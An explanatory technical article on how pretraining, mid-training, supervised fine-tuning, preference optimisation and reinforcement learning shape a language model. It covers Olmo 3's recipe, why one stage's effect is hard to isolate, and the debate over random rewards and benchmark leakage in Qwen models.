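# How pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation each shape a language model, and why their effects are hard to separate

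## Pretraining, fine-tuning and preference optimisation: what each stage does

A language model is a computer program that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Developers train the model in stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest, adjusts it to predict the next token in a very large text corpus. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts it to reproduce example answers to prompts. Preference optimisation shifts it towards answers that a judge rated better and away from those rated worse. Many recent pipelines add a mid-training stage before SFT, and most now end with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

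All these stages change the model's weights, a large set of numbers, and each later stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. A model that has been through only pretraining, and perhaps mid-training, is called a base model, and all training after that is called post-training.

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to an answer $y$ after a prompt $x$. The model builds this probability one token at a time:

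$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. To generate text, software draws one token from the distribution, appends it and repeats.

### Pretraining

In pretraining there is no prompt, only documents from a corpus $D$. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the negative log-probability of each token that actually came next:

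$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over documents. At each step, the training software computes the gradient, the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the other way. Suppose the model gave probability 0.2 to the token that came next and 0.5 to another token. The loss is $-\log 0.2$, about 1.61. The gradient pushes the correct token's score up with strength 0.8, the difference between 1 and 0.2. It pushes every other token's score down with strength equal to that token's probability, which is 0.5 for the other token in this example.

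Over a whole corpus, these pushes balance when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Formally, the loss has the same gradient as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data's distribution to the model's (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*). KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Pretraining therefore rewards only fidelity to the corpus. If a passage continues with a false claim seven times in ten, the model minimises its loss by giving that claim a probability of 0.7.

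Olmo 3 is a convenient example of the scale of training because the Allen Institute for AI released its data, code and checkpoints from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two model sizes, with 7 and 32 billion weights. The pretraining mix contains about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and similar sources. The team trained the 7B model on all of it once and stopped the 32B run at 5.5 trillion tokens.

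### Learning-rate decay, mid-training and forgetting

The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. Developers usually raise it quickly at the start, hold it high or lower it slowly, and shrink it towards the end of the run so that the weights settle. For Olmo 3 7B, it rose over 2,000 steps to a peak of $3\times10^{-4}$ and then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that. The 1B experiment in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) instead used a constant rate for 200 billion tokens, with separate runs branching off along the way, each of which lowered the rate to zero over 5 billion tokens. The schedule affects comparisons between checkpoints because one taken from the middle of a cosine run has had only part of its decay.

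Mid-training uses the pretraining loss on better-chosen text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) defines it as an intermediate phase that mixes specialised data, such as code, mathematics or instructions, with general pretraining text, and treats continued pretraining as the limiting case with no general text. Other papers use the two terms interchangeably. Olmo 3's mid-training mix holds 100 billion tokens and deliberately includes instruction data and worked reasoning traces, so the base model has already been trained on the kind of material used in SFT. Training on a further 50 billion tokens (100 billion for the 32B model) then extends the length of text the model can handle.

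Fine-tuning can make a model forget some of what it learned in pretraining. Liu and colleagues measure forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text, $J_P(\theta_K)-J_P(\theta_0)$, where $J_P$ is the average loss on the pretraining distribution, $\theta_0$ the weights at the start of fine-tuning and $\theta_K$ the weights after $K$ steps. Their bound on this rise has two parts, one that grows when the gradients of the old and new tasks conflict and another that grows when the model starts out poor at the new task. Both depend on the starting weights, which mid-training changes. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned 1B models on school mathematics problems, the loss on held-out web text ended at 3.134 for the model with ordinary pretraining and at 3.018 for the one that had trained on a maths mix beforehand. None of their models was larger than 1B.

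### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT keeps the log-likelihood loss and changes the data. Each example now has a prompt $x$ and a demonstration answer $y$, and the software usually counts only the answer's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{SFT}}}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Song and colleagues express this as weights on tokens. In pretraining every token has weight 1, while in SFT the prompt tokens have weight 0 and the answer tokens have weight 1. The model still reads the prompt but isn't trained to predict it. Training raises the probability of the demonstration's answer token by token, with the demonstration's own earlier tokens as context. The loss doesn't compare this answer with others, and it treats a correct answer in different words as wrong wherever the wording departs from the example.

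The demonstrations once came mainly from people, but Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model, learned from answers written by other models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and filtered for correctness, repetition and licensing. About 2.3 million prompts yielded 45.4 billion tokens for the 7B model, which is a large amount for SFT. The chat variant, Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, used 3.4 billion tokens, and the 1B experiment in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* used about 0.46 billion tokens of maths solutions after 200 billion tokens of pretraining.

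### Preference optimisation with a reward model

Preference data come as triples: a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model $r(x,y)$, which gives every answer a single number. They fit it so that differences in reward account for the judges' choices:

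$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model, or "policy" in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, then generates its own answers and trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

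The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on the policy for diverging from it. Without the penalty, the policy can learn to produce odd text that the reward model scores too highly.

This objective has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

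where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the ideal policy is the reference model with its answers reweighted. If one answer earns $\beta$ more reward than another, the odds between them shift by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. An answer to which the reference model gives next to no probability needs an enormous reward to become common. The result of preference optimisation is therefore a product, in the literal sense, of the reward and of whatever SFT left.

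No one can compute that solution directly for all possible answers, so RLHF approaches it by sampling. The classic algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation). For each token it uses an advantage $A_t$, an estimate of how much better things turned out than expected, with the expectation coming from an additional learned model. It then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

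Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the samples, and the clip function keeps the ratio $\rho_t$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Once a good token has become $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as before, raising its probability further does not increase the objective until the model draws fresh samples. This keeps a single batch from moving the policy too far.

### Direct preference optimisation

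*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that one can skip both the reward model and the sampling. The trick is to read the exact solution backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $\log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of $y_l$ from that of $y_w$. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ leaves the DPO loss:

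$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(x,y_w)-\ell_\theta(x,y_l)]\big),\qquad \ell_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ is an answer's log-ratio, the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The other symbols mean what they meant before. The KL penalty has not gone away; it now acts through the reference model inside the ratios.

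At the first step the policy is an exact copy of the reference model, so both ratios equal 1, both logarithms equal 0, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=-\log\tfrac12=\log 2\approx0.693$ for every pair. The gradient still raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, each with strength $\beta/2$. This push weakens as the log-ratio for $y_w$ rises relative to that for $y_l$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer 1.5 times as likely as under the reference model and the rejected one 0.8 times as likely, the loss falls to about 0.662. Halving both answers' probabilities would leave the loss unchanged, because it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios.

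A DPO run needs little data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which repeats the later stages of the OLMo 2 1B pipeline, used 371,767 pairs in one pass of 2,905 updates. Its SFT stage used 861,812 examples and two passes. Olmo 3 used between 150,000 and 260,000 pairs for DPO. Its developers divide each log-ratio by the length of the answer, and the loss still starts at $\log 2$.

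Preference optimisation doesn't always use anyone's preferences. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues took each preferred answer from a 32B Qwen3 model and each rejected answer from a 0.6B model of the same family, without anyone comparing the two. They assumed that the larger model reasons better. The loss works on any pairs with a consistent difference, and the model being trained learns that difference.

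### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the model's own sampled answer is correct, and the result is the reward. For mathematics, Olmo 3's checker cleans up the final answer and uses algebra software to compare it with the known answer. For code, it runs test cases. For instructions such as a required format, it applies a function for each constraint.

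The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which does without PPO's extra model. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of the $i$-th answer and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Take four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx1.73$ and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including the wasted steps in a correct solution. The update then raises the log-probability of the correct answer and lowers that of the other three, while PPO's clipping limits the size of the change.

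If all four answers are correct, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Olmo 3's training code discards groups with identical rewards and samples more prompts to fill the batch. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that inflates the advantages on prompts that are nearly always or almost never solved. Without it, the advantages in the example become 0.75 and $-0.25$. The code also has no KL penalty, while the OLMo 2 repeat in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* kept one with a coefficient of 0.01. Papers therefore use "GRPO" for somewhat different updates.

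Whether a group contains a correct answer depends on what the model could already do. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p=0.01$ and $k=8$, that is just under 8 per cent, so the algorithm gets no signal on roughly 92 per cent of its visits to that problem. Reinforcement learning has the most scope to improve a model with low pass@1 and high pass@k, because the model can produce correct answers but seldom does.

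Preference optimisation and RL with verifiable rewards are easy to confuse because both may use PPO or GRPO, but the algorithm and the source of the reward are separate choices. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous Olmo generation, lists settings for PPO with a verifiable reward, and GRPO can equally well use a learned reward model. The source of the reward matters when interpreting evidence, because a result about a model rewarded for correct sums may not hold for one rewarded for pleasing a judge. Actual pipelines also combine the two kinds of reward. About a fifth of the prompts in Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning stage are general chat, where another language model grades the answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

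### Fixed text and the model's own samples

The methods also differ in where their training text comes from. Pretraining, mid-training, SFT and the usual form of DPO use text that exists before training begins, while PPO and GRPO use text that the current model, or a very recent copy, has just produced. Fixed text lets a developer train the model on any answer, including one it would never have written, and the gradient is largest where the model assigns the text low probability. A model trained on its own samples can learn only from what it already produces at least occasionally, but the training corrects mistakes it actually makes.

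How deep the difference goes is open to argument. Song and colleagues start from the basic policy gradient,

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected reward. With rewards of 0 and 1 this is the SFT gradient, computed on the model's own correct answers. They conclude that training is one likelihood objective with a changing supply of data, and that the familiar stages are the special case in which each source has the stage to itself. In their controlled test, a 124-million-parameter model trained on logic puzzles with overlapping sources beat the staged version at equal compute. That is a very small model on artificial tasks. The algebra stands regardless of scale for the reward schemes that they cover, though GRPO and DPO also push rejected or failed answers down, something that a loss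 with only non-negative weights on text never does.

### How large the stages are

The table lists the stages of Olmo 3 Think 7B as Ettinger and colleagues report them. The token figures in the last two rows are arithmetic estimates. For DPO, 150,000 pairs with at most about 16,000 tokens per answer contain no more than 5 billion tokens. For reinforcement learning, 1,400 steps with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt produce about 717,000 answers, which average more than 10,000 tokens each.

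| Stage | Training text | Amount | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | 5.93 trillion tokens | 100% |
| Mid-training | Selected maths, code, question answering, instructions, reasoning traces | 100 billion tokens | 1.7% |
| Long-context extension | Long documents plus mid-training data | 50 billion tokens | 0.8% |
| SFT | Answers written by other models | 45.4 billion tokens | 0.8% |
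| DPO | Answers from a stronger and a weaker model | 150,000 pairs (under 5 billion tokens) | under 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own answers | 104,869 prompts (over 7 billion tokens) | about 0.1% |

Token counts are a poor guide to how long a training stage takes, and a worse one to how much it influences the model. For the 32B model, the team spent about 47 days on the base model and 9 on post-training. Post-training took a sixth of the total time for around a hundredth of the tokens, partly because the team ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings. The learning rate also differs between stages. For DPO on the 7B model it was $8\times10^{-8}$, some 600 times lower than for SFT.

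### From the three-step recipe to merged specialists

The sequence of SFT, reward model training and PPO dates from InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in March 2022. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how later models changed it. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta ran the reinforcement learning step several times, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. For Llama 3 (2024), it dropped online reinforcement learning. In each of six rounds, the reward model picked the best of several sampled answers, which Meta used for SFT and then DPO. Later that year, the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 used SFT, then DPO, then RL with verifiable rewards, a term it introduced. Olmo 3 follows the same order.

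DeepSeek R1 changed the balance between these stages in January 2025. Its developers first ran GRPO on the base model with no SFT. They then built the released model from a short SFT stage, reinforcement learning on reasoning, a second SFT stage on the best sampled answers, and a final round of reinforcement learning. SFT now served to prepare the model for reinforcement learning and to correct problems it left behind. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a podcast discussion of the same survey, Timbers observes that DPO started to disappear from the leading recipes at this point, and that preferences were incorporated through the reward instead.

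Training recipes in 2026 have more parts. GLM-5 goes through three reinforcement learning stages in sequence, for reasoning, for tasks that involve acting with tools, and for general use. For MiMo Flash v2, Xiaomi trains about six specialist models after SFT, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then merges them by distillation. The final model writes an answer, the relevant specialist supplies probabilities for each token, and training reduces the KL divergence between the final model's probabilities and the specialist's. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra use this method with ten or more specialist teachers. Lambert and Timbers give two main reasons for it. They say that reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and tool use in a single run eventually improves some skills at the expense of others, and that separate teams can build specialists in parallel. Not every developer has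 adopted the method, and closed laboratories publish too little to show whether they use it.

Both men worked on Olmo 3. In the Interconnects discussion, Lambert acknowledges that Olmo 3's simple three-stage recipe no longer resembles what the leading laboratories do with models that reason and use tools. It is also the recipe whose data and intermediate checkpoints outsiders can access.

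## Why one stage's effect is hard to isolate

Suppose a developer adds DPO to a pipeline and the finished model refuses fewer harmful requests than before. DPO made a difference, but it acted on weights produced by a particular pretraining run and SFT run. The same DPO might have had a larger effect on other weights, or none.

Write $Y(a,b,c)$ for some measured behaviour of the finished model, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for the developer's choices at pretraining, SFT and preference optimisation. A choice covers data, algorithm and settings. The effect of replacing $c_0$ with $c_1$ is

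$$\Delta_c(a,b)=Y(a,b,c_1)-Y(a,b,c_0)$$

Both terms are results of complete pipelines, and $c_0$ can mean either skipping the stage or running another version of it. Nothing guarantees that $\Delta_c$ is the same for every $a$ and $b$. The amount by which it changes from one base model to another is the interaction:

$$I=\Delta_c(a_1,b)-\Delta_c(a_0,b)$$

In this invented example, two base models go through the same SFT and the same DPO. The percentages are the shares of harmful requests refused.

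| | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | Effect of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 80% | 70% | −10 points |
| Base model B | 80% | 50% | −30 points |

DPO's effect is −10 points for one model and −30 for the other, so the interaction is 20 points. The average effect of −20 matches neither model. A developer who compared the two models after SFT would have found no difference between them.

The scores also don't determine how much of a drop is due to the base model and how much to DPO. Going from model A without DPO to model B with it lowers the score by 30 points. Swapping the base model first has no effect, and adding DPO then lowers the score by 30. Adding DPO first lowers the score by 10, and swapping the base model then lowers it by another 20. Averaging the two orders is a convention that attributes 20 points to DPO and 10 to the base model.

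Some interactions depend on the scale of measurement. A fall from 90 to 80 per cent is smaller in percentage points than one from 60 to 40 per cent, but both reduce the odds of refusal by a factor of 2.25. The odds scale is relevant because the exact solution of preference optimisation multiplies odds. In the table, both models start at 80 per cent and end at different rates, so no change of scale would remove the interaction.

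### What gets in the way

A later training stage starts from all of a model's weights, but a test score captures very little about them, so two models with the same score can respond very differently to the same further training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two OLMo checkpoints both scored 3.5 per cent on synthetic arithmetic, then reached 8.5 and 55 per cent in their best runs under the same reinforcement learning.

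The order of the stages is another difficulty, and the notation $Y(a,b,c)$ doesn't show it. Each stage updates the weights left by the previous one, so SFT followed by reinforcement learning can produce a different model from the reverse order. DeepSeek R1's pipeline alternates the two, so "the effect of SFT" could mean the effect of the first SFT stage, the second, or both.

The stages' names are also only a loose guide to what they contain. Some base models, such as Olmo 3's, have already trained on instructions and reasoning traces. SFT will probably seem to add less to these models than to others, because they have already learned some of what it teaches. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study a general form of this problem in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Training on the test task means using knowledge of an evaluation when preparing training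 data, for instance by adding exercises of the same kind. It differs from leakage, in which the test questions themselves get into the corpus, and they don't regard it as malpractice, but it still distorts comparisons. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, newer models seemed to get more accuracy than older ones from the same pretraining compute. After adjusting for training on the test task, they found that old and new models followed the same scaling law.

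One remedy is to give every model the same task-specific training before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) does this using a single example, followed by reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions, with no separate training set. Model rankings on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, then agreed much more closely. However, the scores now measure what a model can do after a little practice, and a developer may want to know what it does without any.

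Base and chat models need different tests. Chat models are trained with a template that puts fixed markers around the user's message and the reply, and a base model may never have learned to use it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the official chat template sharply lowered the scores of two Qwen base models on maths problems. If a model is tested in the template before and after training, the measured gain includes the effect of learning the template. Testing each version in its best format avoids this, but the two scores then come from different tests.

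Most developers release a model's weights but not its training corpus, which leaves $a$ unknown. An outsider can compare a Qwen model with a Llama model, but the two differ in data, architecture and much else.

Models trained in the same way can also differ by chance. When Mao and colleagues trained one OLMo 2 checkpoint with correct rewards and four different seeds, the final scores ranged from 61.5 to 90.5 per cent. Repeat runs of the Pythia suite show that the pretraining seed also affects results. This noise affects estimates of interactions most, because each estimate combines scores from four pipelines. If the scores of independent runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, an interaction estimated from one run of each pipeline has a standard deviation of 10. Reducing that to 2.5 takes 16 seeds per pipeline.

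Finally, developers choose which checkpoint goes on to the next stage. Repeating a stage to find good settings, as the Olmo 3 team did, is sensible, but it makes the choice at one stage depend on the results of the stages before it. Keeping only the best run also exaggerates the stage's typical effect. In another of Mao and colleagues' experiments, eight runs started at 13.5 per cent and gained 26.8 points on average. The best reached 77.5 per cent, so a developer who kept only that run would report a gain of 64 points.

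### The same recipe, or a recipe retuned for each branch?

To compare two pretraining choices, one holds the later stages fixed. That could mean running exactly the same recipe on both branches:

$$Y(a_1,b,c)-Y(a_0,b,c)$$

It could also mean giving both branches the same freedom to tune, where $H$ is the set of settings that the developer is willing to try:

$$\max_{h\in H}Y(a_1,b,c_h)-\max_{h\in H}Y(a_0,b,c_h)$$

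Comparing two branches at the same learning rate can favour a different branch than comparing each at its own best rate. In an invented case, branch A scores 70 at a low learning rate and 60 at a high one, while branch B scores 62 and 74. A wins by 8 points if both use the low rate, and B wins by 14 if both use the high rate. If each uses its own best rate, B wins by 4.

Comparing base models with a fixed recipe suits a team that will swap the base model and change nothing else, but a team that wants to know which base model can lead to the better product is better served by retuning the recipe for each one. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and Lyu, 2025) argues for tuning in a related case, where small trial models are used to choose pretraining data. It found that minor changes to the training settings could reverse which data looked better, so using identical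 settings did not make the comparison fair. Because full tuning takes a lot of compute, the paper proposes training the small models with a lower learning rate instead, which made the trials much more reliable across 23 data recipes. The evidence comes from pretraining, but the argument isn't specific to it.

Mao and colleagues formally define a checkpoint's reachability as the highest expected score that any allowed training procedure can achieve from it within a budget. One fixed procedure gives only a lower bound, so a poor result doesn't prove that the checkpoint had little potential. If the procedure is retuned for each checkpoint, the search budgets need to be equal, because a checkpoint that gets more attempts will tend to score higher.

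Using the same recipe for both branches doesn't make their training identical. In DPO, each branch has its own reference model. In reinforcement learning, each branch trains on its own answers. If the code skips groups of answers with identical rewards, as Olmo 3's does, the two branches can also learn from different problems.

### Counting the runs

The obvious design is to try every combination. With three options at each of four stages (pretraining, mid-training, SFT and preference optimisation), that makes $3^4=81$ final models. If every branch reuses the earlier runs that it shares with others, the number of stage runs is

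$$3+9+27+81=120$$

per seed, against 324 if each pipeline starts from scratch. Three seeds raise 120 to 360. Trying five settings for each final-stage run would take 405 runs at that stage alone, again per seed.

Sharing runs also weakens the statistical evidence. The 81 models come from only three pretraining runs, so the 27 models from each run share its accidental features and are not independent evidence about a pretraining choice.

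A smaller design starts from one reference pipeline and changes one stage at a time. It needs nine final models and 24 stage runs, but it can't detect interactions because it never changes two stages together. Interactions do occur in practice. EvoLM, a suite of more than 100 models, measured one between model size and the number of training tokens.

Olmo 3's 32B base model took 47 days to train, so training three such models one after another on the same hardware would take 141 days before any post-training began. This is why researchers have run the full design only on small models, and so often take one popular base model and vary the last stage.

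### Random rewards and Qwen's maths scores

That habit led to a well-documented misattribution. By early 2025, many papers were reporting that new kinds of reward improved reasoning, but many had tested mainly Qwen models. That June, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reported training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and deliberately bad rewards. This is reinforcement learning with checkable answers, not human preferences. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

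| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the true answer | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | Matching the commonest of 64 answers sampled before training | 27.1 points |
| Incorrect label | Matching a wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 points |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Format | Putting something in an answer box | 13.8 points |

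Reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points compared with no reinforcement learning, and by 7.7 points compared with the same training with random rewards. Both figures are valid values of $\Delta_c$, with different choices of $c_0$, but only the 7.7 measures the effect of knowing the right answers.

Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from the spurious rewards, and some got worse. A researcher who had tested only Qwen might have concluded that the algorithm could teach mathematics from random rewards.

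Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to behaviour learned in pretraining. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run it. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 per cent. If the accuracy of both kinds of answer had stayed the same, that shift alone would account for about 10 points of the 21.4-point gain.

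Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with a sentence proposing to use Python raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same sentence cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. Whether using Python helped therefore depended on the model, and reinforcement learning was only one way to bring out that behaviour.

It is less clear why random rewards should push a model in any consistent direction, since GRPO's advantages then average zero. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far an update can raise a token's probability. If the upper limit is a factor of 1.2, a token with probability 0.5 reaches it at 0.6. A token at 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, which is impossible, so the upper limit never restrains tokens that are already very likely. When they switched clipping off, the gain did not appear reliably. Chen, Li and colleagues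 (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the reverse. In their runs the score often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, and clipping never affected more than 0.2 per cent of tokens.

### Had Qwen already seen the test?

Wu and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that MATH-500 problems had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. They showed models the first 60 per cent of each problem and asked for a continuation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On the newer LiveMathBench, both scored zero. This is strong evidence of leakage, even without access to the corpus. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) later found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B but no sign of memorisation in Llama or OLMo 2.

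To test whether leakage caused the gains, Wu and colleagues generated fresh arithmetic problems and repeated the training. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards severely reduced performance. They conclude that random rewards had only helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers. However, the new problems are also long calculations with many decimal places, on which the model is much less sure of its next token than on MATH-500. By Wu and colleagues' own account of clipping, that uncertainty would weaken the effect. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues found that rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, which fits the leakage account better.

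Chen and colleagues replied that the deciding factor is how well the model already does on the training problems. Random rewards helped a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, possibly contaminated too, did not match it. But they acknowledge that the Llama's base and teacher models both show contamination on MATH-500, so contamination could also explain their main counterexample.

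Part of the gain may have come from how the models were tested. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had reported starting scores well below the official or standardised ones. Better prompts and answer parsing could have produced some of the improvement without any change to the model's weights.

The best evidence that leakage doesn't explain everything comes from Mao and colleagues, who used OLMo 2 and synthetic problems. They trained one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from 5 billion tokens into mid-training on the same stored answers, with the same coin-toss rewards. With answers from the earlier checkpoint, the mean gains over 16 runs were 0.6 points for the earlier model and 4.5 for the later one. With answers from the later checkpoint, they were 2.9 and 13.7. The last stage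 was identical for both models, down to the text, but its effect still depended on the starting weights. The result is fragile, though. In ordinary random-reward training, only three of twelve mid-training checkpoints gained more than 10 points on average, and at least one lost 11.8. OLMo 2's mid-training data also include task-focused material, so training on test-like material may explain part of what leakage can't.

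*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, calls the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. The practical advice is less disputed. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing a method on several model families and running spurious rewards as a control, which amounts to using a stricter $c_0$ and more than one $a$.

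## Theory: how each kind of update moves a model's probabilities

Mao and colleagues' coin-toss experiment showed that the same final training stage can change two models by very different amounts. Theory can explain why for a single training step. All of a model's answers depend on the same weights, so a step that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others, by amounts that depend on the model's earlier training.

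### One step on one example

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write this side effect as a product of three terms. The model takes one step on a prompt $x_u$ with target $y_u$, and one then looks at its prediction for another prompt, $x_o$. For a one-token answer, the log-probabilities change by

$$\Delta\log\pi^t(y\mid x_o)=-\eta\,\mathcal{A}^t(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}^t(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal{G}^t(x_u,y_u)+O(\eta^2)$$

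Here $t$ counts training steps, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the left side has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The last term covers errors that shrink with the square of $\eta$. The other terms all involve logits, the raw scores $z$ that the model computes for each token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

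- $\mathcal{G}=\nabla_z\mathcal{L}(x_u,y_u)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training example. It sets the direction and strength of the push. In SFT it equals $\pi(\cdot\mid x_u)-e_{y_u}$, where $e_{y_u}$ has a 1 at the target token and 0 everywhere else.
- $\mathcal{K}=\nabla_\theta z(x_o)\,\nabla_\theta z(x_u)^\top$ measures how much the logits for the two prompts depend on the same weights. Its name is the empirical neural tangent kernel. If the prompts relied on entirely separate weights, $\mathcal{K}$ would be zero and training on one would leave the other alone.
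- $\mathcal{A}=I-\mathbf{1}\,\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)^\top$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. It subtracts the average change, weighted by the current probabilities, because raising every logit equally has no effect.

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and the model gives the target a probability of 0.2 after the training prompt and 0.05 after the other prompt. Let $\eta$ be 0.1 and let $\mathcal{K}$ multiply by 0.5. Then $\mathcal{G}$ is $(-0.8,\,0.8)$ and the logits for the other prompt change by $(0.04,\,-0.04)$. The average of these changes, weighted by the model's probabilities after the other prompt, is $-0.036$. The target's log-probability therefore rises by $0.04 - (-0.036) = 0.076$, and its probability goes from 0.05 to about 0.054.

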